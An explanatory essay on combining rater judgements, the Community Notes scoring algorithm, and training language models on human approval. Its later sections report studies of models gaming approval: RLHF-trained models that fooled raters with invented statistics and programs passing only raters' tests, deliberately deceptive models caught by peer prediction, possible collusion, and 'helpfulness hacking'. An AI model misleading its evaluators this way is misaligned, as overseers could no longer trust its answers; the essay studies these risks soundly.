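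However, most of the "people" were simulated. Li and colleagues got their training verdicts from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to adopt randomly chosen personas. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) also used simulated opinions in *Beyond the Binary*, and they admit that evidence on whether language models capture the variety of human preferences is mixed. Li and colleagues compared their raters with three human experts on a separate test. One of the raters matched the experts' majority 73 percent of the time, against 66 percent for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. This is encouraging, but it tests only whether the rater can predict which option the majority prefers, and not how divided people are.

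Li and colleagues also tested that rater on questions with checkable answers, to see whether learning to predict opinion had harmed its judgement of fact. It chose correctly 46.6 percent of the time overall and 39.6 percent of the time on knowledge questions. They take this as a sign that it had not, because the overall score is close to that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. Comparing the rater with the same model before training would have been a better test.

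## The capital of Pennsylvania and how to recover a fact when most raters are wrong

Nobody asked the students who ranked answers about college whether the deadline was right. But asking raters directly about a fact doesn't always help, since most of them may be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The majority probably remembered only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, while the people who said no probably knew that Harrisburg is the capital.

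### When counting votes works

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority vote can be far more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total probability of 64.8 percent. More raters improve the result, but only if each is right more than half the time.

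| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Philadelphia belongs in the last column. If 65 percent of the public thinks it is the capital, the majority of a random panel of 101 people will give the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

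Condorcet's theorem also requires raters' errors to be independent, and secret voting doesn't ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that raters who can't see each other's votes may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. These common causes usually make raters right or wrong together.

Suppose two-thirds of the questions are straightforward and the rest are misleading. Each rater gets 80 percent of the straightforward ones right but only 20 percent of the misleading ones, so she is right 60 percent of the time overall. The majority of a panel of 101 such raters will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. It will be right about 67 percent of the time instead of 98, and a panel of ten thousand would do no better.

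### Giving accurate raters more weight

If some raters are better than others, a team can give their votes more weight. Suppose a rater who is right 90 percent of the time says a statement is true, and two who are right 60 percent of the time say it is false. If the statement was initially as likely to be true as false and their errors are independent, the odds that it is true are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4,

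or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. A majority vote would have called the statement false. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the better one.

The difficulty is finding out how accurate each rater is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a way to do this for medical records, where doctors may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows which is correct. A team can start by treating the majority answer to each question as true and scoring every rater against it. It then weights the votes by those scores, which changes some of the answers, and scores the raters again, repeating these steps until the scores stop changing. The result can depend on the first guess, so Michael Jordan and colleagues propose a way to calculate a good one.

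A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Two raters with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to 2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The rater who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with each of the others on 58 percent of statements, and the others will agree with each other on 52 percent. A team that knows only these agreement rates can calculate how often each rater is right. For the first rater, (2*p* − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so 2*p* − 1 is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9.

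But 2*p* − 1 could also be −0.8. The first rater would then be right only 10 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, and the three would agree exactly as often as before. The team can't tell from the agreement rates which case it is in, so it has to assume that its raters are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, likewise warn that Dawid and Skene's method can't separate truth from lies if too many raters always give the wrong answer, although they saw no sign of such raters in their own data.

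A shared mistake can also defeat the method. Suppose the two weaker raters both copy their answers from one outdated table, which is right 60 percent of the time. They then agree on everything, while the best rater still agrees with each of them on 58 percent of statements. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 100 percent for the two weaker raters and 58 percent for the best one. Statements with known answers would expose the problem if the table is wrong about some of them. Agreement between raters who usually disagree would also be better evidence, and Community Notes relies on such agreement.

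Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each possible true answer, and how common each answer is. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. The first two often choose category 1 by mistake, and only one item in five belongs there, so the probability that the item belongs in category 1 is 11 percent. It would be 34 percent if both categories were equally common, so the raters' error rates alone are enough to overturn the majority.

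Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on a task in which online workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels for each sentence, at less than half the cost of using trained raters. The method assigned high certainty to most of the labels, even for words on which trained raters had often disagreed. These labels could still be wrong, because the method calculates its certainty by assuming that raters make errors independently.

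### The surprisingly popular answer

Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree requires them to answer many questions. With only one question, a team could instead give more weight to confident raters. But in the Philadelphia case, people on both sides were about equally confident, so weighting by confidence still gave the wrong answer.

Prelec and colleagues propose also asking each person to predict what percentage of other people will say yes, then selecting the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. They call this the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose 65 percent of people say yes, Philadelphia is the capital, but the average prediction across everyone was 80 percent. "No" then gets 35 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 20 percent, so the rule selects "no".

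In the experiment, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can usually guess why other people say Philadelphia, but someone who has never heard of Harrisburg has little reason to expect many people to say no.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes in the first world and 65 percent in the second. People know both percentages but don't know which world they live in, so their average prediction falls between the two. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 65 percent say yes, fewer than they predicted. If it is the capital, 90 percent say yes, more than they predicted. The rule therefore gives the right answer in both worlds, while the majority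 is wrong in the second.

They also prove that no method can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof uses two imaginary questions, one modelled on the Philadelphia question and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
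| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so a method that uses only those numbers has to give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. The predictions differ because the two groups had different background knowledge about how people would vote.

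The proof that the rule works assumes a very large group of people who answer honestly, draw the right conclusions from their evidence and know how the vote would go whether the true answer is yes or no. The rule can still work when some of these assumptions fail. Suppose people predict the vote that would occur if their own answer were correct, so that those who say yes predict 90 percent and those who say no predict 65 percent. The average prediction is then 81 percent, and the rule still selects "no". But people who find the prediction too difficult may just write 50 percent, and if enough of them do, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

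### How well the rule has worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people at MIT and Princeton answered 50 questions about state capitals, and 39 online workers judged 80 trivia statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from pictures whether each of 80 skin lesions was malignant, which biopsies had already established. Twenty art professionals and 20 students estimated the market prices of 90 artworks.

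Overall, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote. On the items for which Prelec and colleagues also measured confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22 percent fewer than a method that picks the answer whose supporters are more confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

The rule made 48 percent fewer errors than majority vote on the state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on the trivia. The capitals suited the rule because every statement named the state's largest city, so anyone who knew the right answer could easily see what mistake others would make. On the trivia, people seem to have had little idea how others would answer. Their average predictions fell between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of the statements, compared with 22 percent of the items in the other studies, so the rule had few chances to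 overturn the majority.

In the art study, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias that most people shared. People know that expensive art is rare, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar work expensive. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had about a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals priced it that high only 10 percent of the time. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

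The rule can also overturn a majority that is right. Suppose 94 percent of raters say that astronauts landed on the moon, but on average they expect 97 percent to say so. "No" is surprisingly popular, with 6 percent of the votes against an expected 3 percent, so the rule selects it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that people know how many doubters there would be if the landings were real, but in practice they may underestimate how common a false belief is. A team can't tell from the votes and predictions alone whether an unexpectedly large minority is better informed or believes a false rumour.

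People can also manipulate the rule. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that it assumes they don't act strategically, but a rater who wants "no" to win can predict that hardly anyone will choose it. The predictions become impractical when raters have to rank many answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that extending the original method directly would require a predicted percentage for every possible ranking, and just five answers have 120 possible rankings. It proposes asking each person to predict only the group's top answer or a single ranking.

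### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging dishonest predictions with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Prelec published in 2004. It rewards people for accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual to its predicted share of votes. In the example, "no" scores ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. Under the method's assumptions, people maximise their expected score by answering honestly.

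The truth serum is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score a person's answer using other people's answers instead of an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Two models answer the same question, and a third, called the expert, estimates how likely the second model's answer is, both before and after it reads the first model's answer. The first model's score is

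ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

If the estimate rises from 20 to 60 percent, the score is ln 3, or 1.10. If it falls from 20 to 10 percent, the score is −0.69. The models swap roles, and each model's scores are added up. An informed answer should help the expert predict what other models will say, including their mistakes, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong.

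Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters and no access to the correct answers. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

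They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew.

These results are encouraging, but the training experiment does not test the Philadelphia problem. Only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive, so the other three were presumably trying to answer correctly. Peer-prediction training also had little effect on the same kind of model when researchers had not first trained it to deceive. The experiment shows that the method can undo deception researchers introduced, but not that it can correct a mistake most models share.

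Qiu and colleagues prove that if the other models and the expert are honest, a model can't expect to gain by lying. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption for large, varied groups, provided that everyone's expectations come from the same population. Their theorems don't cover models that collude, which they leave for further research. If every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert learned to expect the swap, their answers would predict one another as well as honest ones.

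The proof also concerns whether answers are honest, not whether they are true. A model that mistakes Philadelphia for the capital is still honest when it gives that answer. If most of the other models make the same mistake, its answer may also help the expert predict theirs.

### A fact that some raters can reach

All these methods need at least some raters to have evidence of the right answer. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, everyone would say Philadelphia is the capital because it is famous, and no way of combining the votes would recover the right answer. Asking raters to predict each other's answers wouldn't help either, because nobody would have a reason to expect a different answer.

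These methods also require a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Condorcet's theorem and its successors, but adds that the answer can be a fact that a society created before the vote. A team could therefore use these methods to find out whether most members of a community take offence at a joke. Someone who knows the community well might be right about this when most raters are wrong. But if raters disagree because they want different things from a model's response, there may be no mistake to correct.

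Prelec and colleagues claim that their rule also suits panel decisions about artistic merit. But their art study asked about market prices, which they could check, so it is no evidence that the rule can identify good art. If 65 percent of raters say licorice is tasty but they expected 80 percent to say so, the rule gives the odd result that licorice is not tasty, because "no" is surprisingly popular. The team has learned only that fewer people like licorice than the raters thought.

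## Community Notes and agreement between raters who usually disagree

Adding raters doesn't help if they all share a mistake, but it may help to look for agreement between people who seldom share mistakes. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on this idea. Contributors, who are ordinary users, write short notes that correct a post or add context, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

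Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. X reported about 1.3 million contributors by November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission from ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation. Other platforms have adopted similar systems. Meta says in *Community Notes* that it doesn't think it should be the arbiter of truth and that it wants to surface information people find helpful. Raters are therefore judging whether a note is helpful, which may or may not be evidence that it is true.

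### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm they built at Twitter. It counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is an overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's own term. The last term is the product of the rater's and the note's positions on an axis of opinion. If both are on the same side, the product is positive and raises the predicted rating.

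The algorithm places raters along an axis without any information about their politics. It calculates the positions that best reproduce the ratings, so people who like the same notes end up near each other. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the axis closely matches left and right in practice.

Only the note's own term counts towards the label "helpful". In the 2022 version, a note was "helpful" if its term was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if its term was −0.08 or below. Any other note stayed at "needs more ratings", and the public didn't see it.

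Suppose eighty raters sit at +1 on the axis and twenty at −1. In the first group, 90 percent rate note P helpful, but only 10 percent of the second group do. Note Q gets 60 percent from each. If we ignore the penalties described below and set the overall mean and everyone's leniency to zero, P's two terms must satisfy

i_n + f_n = 0.9 and i_n − f_n = 0.1,

so i_n is 0.5 and f_n is 0.4. For Q, i_n is 0.6 and f_n is 0.

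| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the eighty | 90% | 60% |
| Helpful ratings from the twenty | 10% | 60% |
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Note's own term | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A plain average favours P, but the notes' own terms favour Q. If another thousand raters joined the larger group and voted as it does, P's average would rise to nearly 0.9 while its own term stayed at 0.5. (These terms aren't comparable with the 0.40 threshold, because the real algorithm fits an overall mean as well.)

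The result depends on where zero is on the axis. If the groups sit at +0.4 and −1.6, so that the average rater is at zero, P's own term is 0.74 again. The formula fits the same ratings equally well, so the ratings alone can't determine where zero should be. The real algorithm adds penalties for large terms (regularisation), and the penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on positions. Wojcik and colleagues made it higher so that the algorithm would attribute as much as possible to viewpoint before giving a note credit of its own.

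After a first fit, the 2022 algorithm also dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, as well as those who had written too many poor notes, and then fitted the formula again. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this gives more influence to people who agree with the provisional answer, so it could exclude a few well-informed dissenters. However, raters can't pass the agreement filter by simply copying the label, because it counts only ratings they gave before the label appeared.

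Community Notes (2025) documents several later additions, including separate fits for particular topics and for regions where the feature is new. A note can also become "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is no higher than 0.3. Community Notes holds back every successful note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status as more ratings arrive. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from the team that runs the feature, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can succeed.

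### Why the other side's approval is better evidence

Suppose a note correcting a politician's claim is as likely to be true as false. Her opponents enjoy seeing her corrected, so most of them approve 90 percent of true notes like this one and 60 percent of false ones. Her supporters are reluctant to approve such notes, and most of them approve 50 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones.

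If her opponents approve, the odds that the note is true are 0.9 to 0.6, a probability of 60 percent. If her supporters also approve, and the two camps' errors are independent, the odds rise fivefold to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. Asking ten thousand more opponents would only confirm that opponents approve. Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, and the errors of two camps with opposite biases are closer to independent than the errors of people in the same camp.

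These figures are invented, but Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, compared politically balanced groups with professional fact-checkers. Facebook supplied 207 news articles that its software had flagged for fact-checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans hired online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence. Half of these raters also saw who had published the article.

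The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. When laypeople could see the publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and that of 22 at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that small balanced crowds agree with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with each other.

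The comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it is, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated with each of the three at 0.62, they would correlate with the average at about 0.72. The crowd therefore agrees with the average slightly less than a fourth fact-checker would, but its performance is still impressive for people who read only a headline.

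When Allen and colleagues picked one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher 86 percent of the time. The figure was at least 90 percent for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, but between 74 and 78 percent for the rest. This fits the idea that the crowd was responding to something real that is easier to see in some articles than in others. But the crowd and the fact-checkers may find the same articles hard for the same reasons, so agreement between them is not quite the same as accuracy.

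A balanced average would give P a score of 0.5 and Q 0.6, as in the example above. Still, the experiment isn't a direct test of Community Notes, because its raters judged the accuracy of articles they didn't choose, whereas contributors on X judge helpfulness and mostly rate whatever they come across.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in two surveys of Twitter users who were not contributors. In the first, of 7,387 people, those who saw a note chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84 percent of ratings to be "helpful", the figure was 22 percent. In the second survey, of 15,935 people, the newer algorithm's figure was 26 percent. The effect may have been smaller because the second survey used notes with lower scores, or because the team had used the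 first survey to help choose the algorithm. Both surveys measured whether readers believed the notes, and a convincing false note would also have changed their minds.

### How accurate the displayed notes are

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is high, but good sources on vaccines are easy to find. The figure also doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, since most proposed notes on vaccines may have been accurate even without its selection.

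*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects but has a weaker standard of truth. For 19,042 posts, it compares notes with the verdicts of Grok, a language model that X users often ask to check posts. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4 percent of the posts Grok labeled false and 10.0 percent of those it labeled true. Among the posts with critical notes, X displayed a note on 27.5 percent of those labeled false and 15.5 percent of those labeled true.

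Multiplying these figures shows that about 7 percent of the posts Grok judged false had a displayed note, compared with 1.6 percent of those it judged true. Posts judged false were more likely to get a note, and their notes were more likely to be displayed, so raters added some information of their own if Grok was mostly right. Some of the displayed notes on "true" posts weren't mistakes, because 37.4 percent of them didn't dispute the main claim and dealt with framing, missing context or details. Where a note did dispute a claim that Grok accepted, either the note or Grok was probably wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

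### Notes that the public never sees

Most proposed notes never appear. Miller and colleagues report that, among human-written notes that have a final label or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent are labeled "helpful" and 9.0 percent "not helpful". Raters have not agreed enough to settle the remaining four-fifths, and may never do so.

Under this rule, displaying a note is good evidence that it is right, but withholding it is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In the example of the politician, a true note wins over both camps only 45 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5), and a false one 6 percent of the time. A note that doesn't win over both camps is therefore true with probability 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.94), or 37 percent.

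Helpful notes also tend to arrive late. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, although most viewing and sharing happens in the first few hours. During hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely seen false posts in ISD's sample had a note. A post may lack a note because nobody has checked it, too few people have rated it, or contributors can't agree about it.

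*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more politically polarised than contributors in general. This may make it harder for a note to win approval from both sides than it would be among ordinary readers.

### Errors that both camps share

The formula removes only differences that follow the axis. Suppose 65 percent of each camp believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those people all rate a note saying so as helpful. The note's own term would be 0.65, higher than Q's, because the two camps agree. The algorithm cannot distinguish approval based on a shared belief from approval based on knowing the answer.

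Left and right may also share an interest. If people of both parties in one country dislike a foreign government, their agreement about a note on that government is much weaker evidence of accuracy than their agreement about a note on a tax bill. The 2022 algorithm used a single axis because a second one barely improved its predictions, so it could easily have missed a division that mattered for only a few notes.

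Raters on both sides may also rely on the same fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes about falsehoods already on record were especially likely to cite professional fact-checkers. Citing them is sensible, but raters who approve such a note are partly repeating the fact-checkers' verdict. If that verdict is wrong, raters on both sides could be wrong too.

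Community Notes has one rule that could catch some shared errors. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, and the algorithm estimates how likely each rater is to do so. If the tag is "surprisingly popular" among people who were unlikely to use it, the note faces a higher threshold or can't be displayed. The rule resembles the method Prelec and colleagues used for the Philadelphia question, except that the expected share comes from the algorithm and not from people's own predictions. The rule still needs enough raters who know the right answer.

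### Truths that divide the camps

Note P, which 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other found helpful, might be entirely accurate. The smaller group may reject it because the truth embarrasses them, or because, like the people who disagreed about scripture and the telescope, they don't trust the source it cites. Its score would be the same in either case. When raters split along the axis over a true claim, the algorithm scores it as it would one side's opinion. ISD reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

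An organised group can also create a division among raters. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the post gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that made the post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and after about a day the note lost that status. Other ratings might have caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

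Because a note needs approval from both sides, one organised side can block a true note more easily than it can get a false one displayed. Under a simple majority rule, a side large enough to win by itself could get a false note displayed. A team that wants to display few false notes therefore has good reason to require approval from both sides, but it should not label the notes that were not displayed as false.

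### Training language models to write notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and X staff, propose using these ratings to train language models. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A language model writes a note, and a reward model predicts how several kinds of rater would judge it. The system uses those predicted ratings to calculate the note's own term, which serves as the training signal. Humans would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X displays.

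This reward model would teach a writer to produce notes like Q, whereas ordinary RLHF, which would fit a reward model to pooled ratings from the eighty and the twenty, would teach it to produce notes like P. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training based on the citation counts of scientific papers, but a high count doesn't by itself require agreement between people who usually disagree.

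Li and colleagues warn that a model trained for high scores could learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding variety as well as predicted scores, and helping raters by having two AI systems argue for and against a note.

The first danger would make approval weaker evidence that a note is true. In the example of the politician, suppose skilful wording raises her supporters' approval of true notes from 50 to 60 percent and of false notes from 10 to 30 percent. Their approval then multiplies the odds that a note is true by 2 instead of 5. For a note that both camps approve, the odds fall to 3 to 1, which lowers the probability that it is true from 88 to 75 percent. More notes would appear and raters would be happier with them, even though the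 notes would be less reliable.

Raters seem to respond to features that a model could learn to imitate. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that notes get better ratings when they cite sources without a political slant. Such a citation is usually a good reason to trust a note, but a writer can cite a respectable source that doesn't support the claim.

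X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, includes a version of Grok that X trained further on data about what raters had found helpful. Miller and colleagues measured the Community Writer's work over four weeks in June 2026.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes displayed as helpful | 52% |
| Views of displayed notes | 55% |
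| Ratings used | 22% |

They also report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86 percent since the writers were introduced. None of these figures measures accuracy, and they don't separate the effect of the extra training from the effects of speed or the filters that discard weak drafts. One filter checks truth without relying on predicted approval, by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited source.

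Other parts of the system may increase the bias against divisive truths. The Community Writer selects posts where it predicts a note will succeed, and it can delete a note after as few as three ratings if failure looks likely. This saves volunteers' time, but an accurate note that one camp would reject regardless would also look like a failure, so the Community Writer may learn to avoid such subjects.

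Li and Bakker, who had both worked on the 2025 proposal, separately tested an AI note writer they built from prompts and web searches. It published 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026, and they used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A rating of "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01, so support for the claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum comes mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters.

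Only 13 percent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. Raters' tags also suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources. These results are evidence of what raters approve of, and an independent check of the same notes would be needed to show whether the AI notes were also more accurate.

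Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to tell Grok what is wrong with a draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Scores generally improved as Grok revised its drafts, most of all when it adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. Even so, collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. A suggestion gives Grok something to check, such as a wrong date or a source that doesn't support the claim, whereas a "not helpful" rating could mean that the note is false or only that the rater's side doesn't like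 it.

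## Models trained on approval, in an experiment and in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A language model trained to write Community Notes that people approve of could learn to sound reliable without being reliable. The same could happen wherever approval is the training signal, because a model can gain more approval either by giving better answers or by making equally bad answers look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens by having people judge a model's answers before and after training, on questions whose correct answers the researchers already knew.

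### Wrong answers that raters accepted

The experiment used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several earlier readers, working without a time limit, had settled which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

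Wen and colleagues first trained two small models, of about 7 billion parameters each, to imitate good answers, and then trained them further for reward. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models in separate runs. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare replies from two models. The other was a specialised model trained on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched raters check programs in a trial and found that the raters wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore set the reward for a program to 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't.

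Afterwards, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right. They did not know which version of the model had written what they were judging. The results cover 250 questions for each task.

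| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialised reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers raters approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that it fell from about 52 percent to about 50 with the general reward model.

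Someone who tossed a coin over each reading answer would be wrong half the time. After training with the specialised reward model, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, so a team would have done better to ignore them. (The exact figure depends a little on the scoring, which counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection.)

Less effort doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after training than before, so a few easily fooled people can't account for the change either.

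The raters' explanations give some idea of what went wrong. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied on tests, and the programs often passed every test the raters thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it was laid out so clearly that its mistake was easy to find.

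Raters' verdicts on programs correlated with one another at 0.63, but with correctness at only 0.49. The two-test reward correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted them better than correctness did. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward instead, accuracy rose and approval of wrong answers grew much less, so the training method itself was not to blame.

### A judge that had not read the story

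Chandna and colleagues read the code for the reading experiment and found that it differed from what the paper suggests. The training program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and GPT-4o classified it as insufficient in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models scored arguments about a story without receiving any of its text.

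A model in this position usually can't work out the right answer, and its judge can't recognise one, so the model can only improve its argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time and presumably argued for it as best they could.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

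Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation has the same limits in practice. This argument has some merit, since the human readers had the passage but only three minutes to read it, and reading it at an ordinary pace would take about fifteen. It is a much weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model that has to answer, and the paper mentions neither decision.

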